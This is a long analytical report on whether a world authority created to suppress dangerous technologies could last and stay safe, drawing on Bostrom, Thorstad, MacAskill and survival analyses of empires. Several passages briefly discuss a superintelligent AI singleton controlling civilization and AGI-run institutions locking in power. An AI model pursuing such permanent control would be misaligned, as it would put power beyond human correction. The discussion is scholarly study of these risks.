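# Would a World Authority Created for Security Stay Stable and Safe?

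## What the authority is and why anyone would create it

Some philosophers argue that weapons of mass destruction may one day become so cheap and easy to make that only a single authority with power over the whole world could stop people from using them. Proposals of this kind go back to the months after Hiroshima, when politicians and scientists began to call for international control of atomic energy. The modern version owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the general type of authority and made the best-known argument for creating one. His argument concerns the danger that the authority would remove, and he says little about what would happen to the authority itself over centuries or much longer.

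### Singletons

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Because of the first requirement, a government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

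The definition doesn't specify who or what makes the decisions. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop. Bostrom also counts some cases with no government. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it then coordinates behaviour across world society, it is an "agency" in his broad sense.

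A singleton also does not have to run everything. It could contain a vast number of people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does, and enforce only a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies (rigidity, inefficiency, a habit of expanding their own powers), though he grants that some would. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which are situations such as arms races where everyone would gain from restraint but each party has a reason to break it.

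Bostrom discusses durability only briefly in the 2005 note. He writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off internal challengers. That is a large assumption, and he doesn't estimate the probability of such stability.

In this report, *the authority* is a singleton set up to suppress dangerous technologies, and its *mandate* is the purpose and limits its founders give it.

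### The argument from dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

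To show what he means by luck, Bostrom imagines a different 1933, the year the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough. Szilard cannot protect the secret by keeping quiet, because other physicists will find it, or by warning them, because the warning gives it away. If the government closes the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists will guess why. If it confiscates glass and batteries, it will miss some. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who holds forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

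The argument depends heavily on how many people would cause mass destruction if they could, and on how many would have to succeed. Bostrom thinks that for any act, however destructive, a small fraction of people would choose it, out of hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. His term *apocalyptic residual* refers to people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy one city, they could ruin civilization without coordinating. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, only one attempt would have to succeed, so the pathogen would be a black ball even if making it took a semi-skilled team of five a year.

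From this Bostrom arrives at the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and intercept individuals or small groups, even when these plan something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
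- The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest to a substantial degree, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than that for an *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Bostrom sets it low because he thinks even a recoverable disaster of this size could justify drastic measures. But a world government that went permanently bad could be an existential catastrophe, even though some of the disasters it was meant to prevent would not be.

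Bostrom considers four possible responses and finds two of them weak. Halting technology altogether is hardly realistic, and success would mean "permanent stagnation", which he classes as an existential catastrophe itself. Slowing particular dangerous lines of research makes sense, but mostly just delays the danger. Changing people's motives does not help much either. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the pool of people willing to use such weapons, would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many willing users a future weapon would need before it ruined civilization, and the answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Halving the pool shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of one order. That lowers the chance of ruin by about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three orders of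 magnitude, and by about 5 if it covers six.

The two remaining remedies would end the semi-anarchic condition. One is *preventive policing* good enough to stop practically any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, software scans the feeds, and officers investigate whatever it flags. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

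The other remedy is *global governance* strong enough to bind states. Policing at home does nothing about a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or about damage that builds up from small contributions by billions of people, as in a far worse version of global warming. It also fails if one country refuses to monitor its citizens and a plague starts there. By "effective global governance", Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), explicitly mean a singleton, which could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states. They take no stand on which is best.

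### What Bostrom endorses, and the dangers he lists

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance. The weight of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

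The reason also supports only a narrow mandate. The authority would need the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority rejects, and to settle disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. It would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. But the argument does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom says that one dominant superpower able to impose its scheme on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis. The case for making the authority decent as well as effective therefore needs other grounds.

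Bostrom does argue against waiting for the danger to appear. Treaties can take decades and a surveillance system takes years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Both would therefore have to be in place beforehand, and Bostrom accepts that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

Bostrom names a few dangers of these remedies. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. World government would create a single point of failure, because a pernicious ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. It would also be further from the people it governs than any national government is, and might drift or become rigid as a result. He had explained in 2005 why these faults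 would be harder to correct than in an ordinary state. When one country among many stagnates, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and their success gives reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these checks would exist. The extreme case is stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that nothing can end.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, a repressive authority would help to produce the people it exists to stop. He takes his central case from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist brutalized during the Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. The effect is therefore a conjecture, but any plan for universal surveillance has to take it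 into account.

### Is the world becoming vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, poison or computer hacking. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, while the heavier weapons also need large support teams. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. This is a fair objection to a per-dollar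 measure, though a thief may still need the support team.

This evidence weakens the claim that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns what some future level of technology will permit, because black balls, if they exist, need not show up as a trend beforehand. In his *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses the example of Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, to show how little past experience of weapons can reveal about new ones. Nielsen argues that people seldom discover dangerous weapons by chance. They discover them by understanding nature well enough to search in the right place, so the fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy one is weak evidence that none exists.

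He also describes a world whose inhabitants don't know it is vulnerable. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its wide deserts are made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip the oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen, strike a spark and set the deserts alight.

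Nielsen's examples show that a vulnerable world is possible, but they don't show how likely it is that humanity lives in one. Hanson's other complaint is stronger on that question. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he suspects that extreme and improbable scenarios likewise make bad policy. Unlikely disasters that more government would prevent have to be weighed against unlikely disasters it would cause, and nobody has a good method for comparing them. He faults Bostrom for looking harder for new benefits of governance than for new harms.

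Ćirković objects to comparing invention to blind draws from an urn. He argues that each technology builds on its neighbours, so researchers could map the possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. This might well reduce the need for surveillance but would hardly remove it, because the last step in his plan is to suppress the worst threats on the map "one way or another", and somebody would have to do that everywhere. The map would also be dangerous. Nielsen compares such discoveries to the demons of folk tales that appear when someone speaks their true name, since knowing what to look for may be most of the work of finding it.

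### Why suppression has to last

An authority of this kind could not do its job and then disband, because people cannot un-invent a dangerous technology. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, even the collapse of civilization does not end the danger. Survivors would remember such a spectacular secret and pass it on. If they forgot it, their descendants would rediscover it as soon as they took up physics again.

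For Bostrom, a vulnerability closes only if someone develops a protective technology that makes the harm affordable to stop, or if technology regresses so far that nobody can do the harm any more (though old stockpiles may remain even then). Otherwise, the world is permanently vulnerable. Protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada thought so in November 1945, when they declared that there could be "no adequate military defence" against these weapons, according to Hansard (1945), the record of the British Parliament. A good defence would end one of the authority's tasks, but science would continue, since stopping it would itself be a catastrophe, and would keep creating new tasks. Meanwhile, the authority could safely allow few lapses, and none against the worst pathogens.

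The philosopher Bertrand Russell saw part of this almost at once. His first known comment on the bomb, *The bomb and civilization* (1945), appeared twelve days after Hiroshima, and the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry treats his speech to the House of Lords that November as an early statement of Bostrom's idea. Russell told the Lords that either war or civilized mankind would come to an end (Hansard, 28 November 1945). He did not trust paper bans, because a country that expected war would lose more by obeying them than by cheating. He thought that whoever held the bomb had to be strong enough to fight a great power. Once a strong international body was the sole holder of atomic energy, he said, it would be "a self-perpetuating system", because habits of political action would grow up around it. Governments soon considered a scheme for international control, the Baruch Plan,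 but it came to nothing. Russell's confidence that the right body would perpetuate itself has therefore never been tested, and he gave little argument for it beyond the remark about habits.

### Survival, fidelity and safety

Russell's phrase combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the authority continues to exist and remains supreme (*survival*), whether it keeps to its mandate (*fidelity*), and whether it does more good than harm (*safety*). An argument that settles one of these may not settle the others, and long survival is worth having only if the authority is safe.

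The first issue is survival, because an authority could be faithful and do a great deal of good without lasting. It might inspect laboratories for three hundred years, stop several man-made plagues and never overstep its charter. If its member states then forgot what a plague is like and stopped paying for the inspectors, it would dissolve, and the knowledge of how to make the plagues would still exist.

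Fidelity can also fail by itself. Suppose an authority whose charter covers only weapons starts using its inspectors to force cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It lasts, and the cuts leave the world better off by sparing billions of people serious harm. But the authority has broken the limits its founders set, and people who approve of the result may still worry about what it will take up next.

In the remaining case, the authority survives and obeys its charter but is not safe. For example, its charter might order it to suppress all research that could lead to a weapon of mass destruction. Almost any research could, so generations of conscientious officials would close one field after another until science stopped for good. This would be what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, an existential catastrophe, and it would result from officials following the founders' instructions.

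## How long it would have to last, and how long institutions have lasted

The work of suppression has no end date, so the authority's chance of survival depends on the period considered. Three hundred years is a long time for a government to last, but philosophers who study humanity's long-run prospects think in millions of years, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions. An institution with a fair chance of lasting three hundred years can have practically no chance of lasting a million.

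### The arithmetic of endurance

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something fails, given that it has lasted until then. If the authority has a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability that it still exists after *t* years is

exp(−*ht*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The average lifetime is then 1/*h* years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires *h* to be 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by a million, or about 7 in 10 million per year. A 90 per cent chance requires about 1 in 10 million.

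| Period | Yearly hazard for a 50% chance | Yearly hazard for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion |

An annual risk of failure that sounds small can be far too high over thousands of years. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 per cent per year. An online essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, calculates that if this rate never changed, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. An authority with the same annual risk of failure would have the same odds.

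The same arithmetic applies to failures from which the authority recovers. Suppose its inspectors strike for a month, or two factions of its police fight each other for a year, before normal operation resumes. If the forbidden weapon is a pathogen that needs only one release, a month may be long enough for someone to release it, and the lapse would then do as much harm as a collapse. A collapse is dangerous mainly because it leaves a gap in suppression, so the world might come through unharmed if a capable successor closed that gap within days.

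Suppose lapses occur at a rate of λ per year and each has a probability *q* of ending in catastrophe. They then add λ*q* to the yearly hazard. One lapse per thousand years, each with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, adds 1 in 10,000 per year. At that rate the chance of a million years without catastrophe is exp(−100), which is effectively zero. To have an even chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long, the authority would have to limit such lapses to one every 144,000 years or, if they still occurred once per thousand years, keep each one so short and local that its chance of causing a catastrophe was below 0.07 per cent.

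### Why longtermists need permanence

*Longtermists* believe, roughly, that the best thing people can do today is to act for the benefit of their far-future descendants. Many also think that an existential catastrophe may come soon, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at one in six this century. The two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because if the risk stayed that high every century, there would probably be no far-future descendants to benefit. Jebari and Adler (2025) note in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

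The usual answer is the *time of perils* hypothesis, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is higher now than it has ever been, but if humanity gets through the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Few people dispute that the present is unusually dangerous, but it is much harder to defend the claim that the risk will fall permanently.

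*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), shows how much the value of such an authority depends on how long it lasts. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction per century. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With *r* at 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one more century, and removing all risk for the next *N* centuries would add *N*. So on this model, an authority that did its job perfectly for three hundred years and then dissolved would add three centuries. That is a great deal, but it is far less than the astronomical value longtermists have in mind. Even cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would add only 45 centuries.

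Reducing risk now is worth more if the danger later passes. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops permanently. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1 per cent per century, 16 if it is 0.1 per cent, and 160 if it is 0.01 per cent. For the value to be this high, the dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the figure of 160 falls to 3.

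In another paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad considers Bostrom's scenario in which humanity remains on Earth for another billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below two in a million, about a hundred thousand times lower than the figures Ord and others give for the present century.

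Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain in any detail how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so fast. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they become richer, until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology, and that it assumes the world spends its resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids, but less well against a plague or a hostile AI, which could travel between planets.

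Thorstad also considers political unity. Several nations already contain at least 5 per cent of humanity, so a government responsible for everyone would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as those nations' governments have. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a reduction in risk that is orders of magnitude larger. He is sceptical that institutions founded today to fight these risks, or their successors, could still exist millions of years from now.

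In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, relies partly on this possibility. The essay suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might permanently neutralize the other risks, and it gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

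Jebari and Adler's argument for political unity does not rely on superintelligence. They define a *world system of governance* as a set of global institutions that people accept as legitimate and that settle disputes between states, make war between them much less likely and help them cooperate. It could be a world state or a dense union of states modelled on the European Union. They reply to Thorstad that such a system would lower the risk by changing how states behave towards one another, not just by giving leaders more people to care about. Great powers that feared each other less would have less reason to run anything like the Soviet bioweapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

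Jebari and Adler accept that the time of perils hypothesis requires this improvement to be permanent or at least very long-lasting. Their evidence that it would be is mostly the opinion of theorists who predict such a system:

- Alexander Wendt holds that states and individuals will struggle for recognition until a world state guarantees it to all of them, and that no other arrangement can be stable.
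- Francis Fukuyama sees liberal democracy as more durable than other regimes, and on the liberal view democracies have little reason to fight one another.
- Daniel Deudney thinks that a system in which states restrain one another's weapons of mass destruction would be stable, at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor.

These are reasons members might want to keep the system, but none comes with an estimate of how often such systems fail. The systems Fukuyama and Deudney have in mind are also much looser than a singleton. Deudney's plan deliberately keeps control of the weapons away from any single centre, so its stability would not carry over to an authority that concentrated control. Jebari and Adler conclude only that the centuries, and perhaps the millennia, after the present danger are likely to be survivable. They don't claim their argument supports a future of a billion years.

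### States and empires

Lasting even one millennium would be unusual. Several researchers have used *survival analysis*, the branch of statistics also applied to human deaths and mechanical breakdowns, to study when states end. They collect states' start and end dates and estimate how the risk of ending changes with age.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used Rein Taagepera's dates for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. He found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which means that an old empire was about as likely to fall in a given year as a young one.

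Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, against about 220 in Arbesman's sample, and half lasted 210 years or more. An exponential distribution with a mean of 298 has a median of 207, so the fit is close, and a formal test found no significant departure from an exponential distribution. The test is lenient, though, because Ciliberti took the mean from the same data being tested.

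An average life of 298 years implies a hazard rate of about 0.34 per cent per year. If the authority had that rate, it would have a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about 3 chances in a quadrillion of lasting ten thousand. Its chance of lasting a million years would be less than 1 in 10^1,400.

Ciliberti also tracked the size of each empire by counting the modern countries inside its borders. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they fell. Longer-lived ones shrank somewhat towards the end, but on average empires collapsed while still close to their usual size. An authority's continued control of the whole world would therefore be weak evidence that it was not close to collapse. Ciliberti suspects that rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis, brought down most large empires.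 But the archaeologist Timothy Kohler says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on the society's internal dynamics.

Kohler was speaking about *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which contradicts the finding of constant risk. Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 premodern states spanning five millennia and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. According to a summary on the website Resilience, the researchers found the same pattern in two databases, and the risk stayed high after it stopped rising. The pattern only partly resembles human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years with no such early plateau.

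Modern states do not fit a single curve either. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political regimes last, found that many countries had a U-shaped failure rate. New regimes were at high risk, those that survived the early unrest faced a steady risk for a period that varied in length, and then the risk rose again as they lost legitimacy. Other countries showed different patterns.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide when a state begins and ends. Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset, which he describes in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), gives dates for over 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that imposes rules on the people of a territory and extracts resources from them by coercion. His end dates reflect rough agreement among experts about when a decisive change took place. Some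 mark the collapse of a whole society, while others mark a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp calls the dataset a work in progress and wants to separate these cases in future.

This distinction matters for the authority because historical hazard rates can overstate or understate the danger. If one group of leaders pushed out another overnight and the inspections carried on, a historian might record the end of a regime although suppression had never stopped. The rates understate the danger when a state loses control of some of its territory but is still recorded as surviving. Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, which broke away from Rome in the third century and lasted only a few years, has its own entry in the data that Ciliberti used, but Rome's entry continues through the same years without a break. A world authority that lost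 several provinces for a few years and then won them back would also count as a survivor, even if somebody in those provinces had used the time to make a plague.

Whichever curve is right for the first two centuries, old states in both sets of studies still failed at rates far above what the authority could tolerate. However, Kemp reports that an analysis of 22 Chinese dynasties found their lifetimes followed a *power law*. Under a power law, the hazard rate keeps falling in inverse proportion to age, so a regime that reaches twice the age faces half the yearly risk. That would be very good news for a long-lived authority, but 22 dynasties in one country are weak evidence for it.

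### Constitutions, firms and two very old offices

The authority would also resemble a constitution, since it has a written mandate, and a company, since it has staff and a job to do. Neither typically lasts long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) examined national constitutions written since 1789 and found a typical lifespan of about 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer, though easy amendment could also weaken fidelity to the original terms. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever their age or line of business. Many merged with or were bought by another firm, so their work may have continued under another name.

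A few institutions have lasted a hundred times as long as the typical constitution. China had emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the lengths of the emperors' reigns and found that they ended at a constant rate over the two millennia, with a half-life of 10 years. A reign had about a 7 per cent chance of ending each year, whether the emperor was new to the throne or had held it for decades. The office lasted for over 2,100 years, while the average holder lasted about 14. Dynasties also changed, and rival states divided the country for long stretches, including most of the time between 220 and 589.

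The papacy is nearly two thousand years old by the Catholic Church's own count. Popes ruled much of central Italy for over a millennium, lost that territory in 1870 and kept the office. The office also survived the period from 1378 to 1417, when two men, and later three, claimed to be pope at the same time. In both cases the title lasted, along with a rule or custom for passing it on and a large number of people who cared who held it, while the holders, the territory and many of the policies changed.

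An authority that lasted only in this way would not be doing its job, which requires keeping up one activity everywhere without interruption. A single determined group could exploit a forty-year dispute over who commanded the authority's inspectors, even if the office survived it intact.

Some of the longest recorded lifespans are uncertain. Two of the five longest-lasting polities in Ciliberti's data are Elam, in ancient Iran, at about 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice, at just over 1,000. Kemp left Elam, the Venetian Empire and the Papal States out of his dataset because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they qualified as states.

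### Whether the record applies to a world authority

The average empire's chance of ending in any given year is about 5,000 times higher than the rate that would give the authority an even chance of lasting a million years, and about 30,000 times higher than the rate that would give it a 90 per cent chance. The authority would differ from past empires in ways that should lower this risk, but they would have to lower it by a factor of thousands.

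The clearest difference is that the authority would have no rivals, so no neighbour could conquer it, as happened to many states. Competition may also explain why older empires were no less likely to end than younger ones. Ciliberti mentions the "Red Queen" effect from biology, in which species must keep adapting because their competitors adapt too, so long experience brings no lasting advantage. An authority without competitors might keep the benefit of what it learned.

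*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the agrarian states of the Old World, and its results give a rough idea of how much the absence of rivals would help. In the standard runs, about 30 per cent of states collapsed through internal crises, and other states annexed the rest. The crises came when the population outgrew the opportunities open to its elite. If annexation and internal crisis were independent risks with constant rates, removing annexation would cut the total hazard by about 70 per cent. The authority would still need a rate some 1,500 times lower. The largest simulated states had few rivals able to invade them, and all of them eventually fell to internal crisis. This result partly reflects the model's assumption that the same demographic pressure acts on all agrarian states. An industrial or automated world might not have that pressure.

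Past states also had rulers who died, officials who forgot or lied, and archives that burned. Better records, longer lives and more reliable staff could remove some of these weaknesses, but removing most causes of failure would not be enough. If the authority's founders eliminated 99 per cent of the hazard that past empires faced, including all wars of conquest, all bad harvests and nearly all palace coups, the remaining 1 per cent would still be about fifty times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. They would have to eliminate every significant cause of failure, including causes that nobody has thought of. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, does not expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones, and he mentions scarcity and perceived unfairness.

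Famous survivors such as Rome and the papacy are weak evidence that a world authority could last long enough. People cite them because they lasted, and chance alone would produce a few long lives among many short-lived institutions. If each of 168 empires faced the average 0.34 per cent chance of ending each year throughout its life, the longest-lived would last about 1,700 years on average, even if it were no sturdier than the rest. Short-lived states are also the most likely to be missing from the records, so the true average life of a state may well be shorter than the average in the databases.

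The historical record also could never show that an institution was safe enough. The empires in Ciliberti's data lasted about 50,000 years in total. Even if none had fallen, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the hazard was below about 6 in 100,000 per year, a limit almost ninety times too high. Showing that a type of institution met the million-year standard would take over four million years of observation without a failure. Any confidence that the authority could last a million years would therefore have to come from understanding how it worked.

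The main reason for hope is that nobody knows the authority's hazard rate, and averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates gives a higher figure than using the average rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point about extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 per cent per year is at least ten times too high. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Stern's figure alone gives a chance of less than one in 22,000.

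Similarly, suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the authority would be about as fragile as an empire and a 5 per cent chance that its risk of collapse would be only 1 in 10 million per year. Its chance of lasting a million years is then about 4.5 per cent, essentially all of it from the second possibility. The estimate therefore depends on how likely an exceptionally durable institution is, and hardly at all on how long the average empire lasted. History offers no example of such an institution. If some past states had been far more durable than others, they would have made up a growing share of the survivors, and the measured risk of collapse should have fallen steeply with age. In the large samples, it stayed level or rose.

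### Lock-in escape velocity

A hazard rate could start much higher than 1 in 10 million and keep falling. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to develop the means of staying in power for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. A short hold on power could then turn into *lock-in*, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain than before. MacAskill calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*.

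He gives no failure rate, but a simple example shows why the idea is powerful. Suppose the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and every term has a 5 per cent chance of failure. The regime then has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing *n* terms, which together last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Passing a million years takes only seventeen terms, which total 1,310,710 years, and the chance of completing them all is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent.

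In the first term, a 5 per cent risk over 10 years is about 0.5 per cent per year, which is worse than the average empire's record. In the seventeenth, the same 5 per cent is spread over 655,360 years and comes to less than 1 in 10 million per year. The regime gets to a million years because its annual risk halves with each new term. Had it stayed at its first-term level, the chance of reaching even 1,000 years would have been about 0.6 per cent.

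This still doesn't make the regime permanent. However long the terms become, a 5 per cent chance of failure in each one drives the probability of survival towards zero. For the regime to have a positive chance of lasting forever, the chance of failure per term must also fall, and fast enough that the chances add up to a finite sum. If the chance starts at 5 per cent and halves each term, the sum is 10 per cent, and the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of never failing. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 5 per cent, the sum grows without limit and failure is certain eventually, though it may take an extremely long time.

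| Chance of failure in each term | Survives past 1 million years (17 terms) | Survives past 1 billion years (27 terms) | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 5%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that | 84% | 82% | 0% |
| 5%, halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that leaders can secure each new term, and the later terms are very long. Around the year 655,000, they would have to set up arrangements with a 95 per cent chance of lasting another 655,000 years. They could learn from all earlier failures, but no previous arrangements would have been tested for that long.

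History also gives reason to doubt that ten secure years are enough to secure twenty. Rulers have always tried to entrench themselves, as MacAskill himself points out with examples from the Albigensian Crusade to Stalin's purges. If early security had helped them this much, old regimes should have been much safer than young ones. Arbesman and Ciliberti found no such effect, and Scheffer's team found that regimes became less safe with age over their first two centuries.

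MacAskill answers that past rulers lacked the means to make their rule last. They died, could not determine the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals afterwards. He thinks new technology could remove all three limits, mainly through institutions run by AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. He also expects that a civilization will eventually discover nearly everything it can, after which no new invention could threaten its rulers. That would help the authority in particular because its list of forbidden technologies would stop growing, although it would still have to suppress everything already on the list.

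Even if he is right, the authority that lasts might not be the one its founders wanted. Leaders may be good at securing their next term because they have put their own security ahead of the mandate. In the University of Exeter's account of the research on ageing states, Scheffer takes some hope from societies that survived their crises and lasted far longer than most, but he adds that they did so only by reinventing themselves. An authority that did the same might become something its founders would have opposed.

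The scheme also needs each term to leave the authority sturdier than before. The economist Robin Hanson expects large systems to grow more complex and rigid as they age. If this is true of a world government, its hazard rate would rise over time, and success in early terms would be weak evidence of success in later ones.

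## Decay in a government without rivals

A world authority with no rivals would be safe from conquest, but rivals may help keep a government competent. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant worried about what would become of a state that had absorbed all the others.

### Kant's objection

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant prefers a world of separate states to the merger of all states under one superior power, although he considers separate states to be in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. His reason is that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He argues that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and then fall into anarchy.

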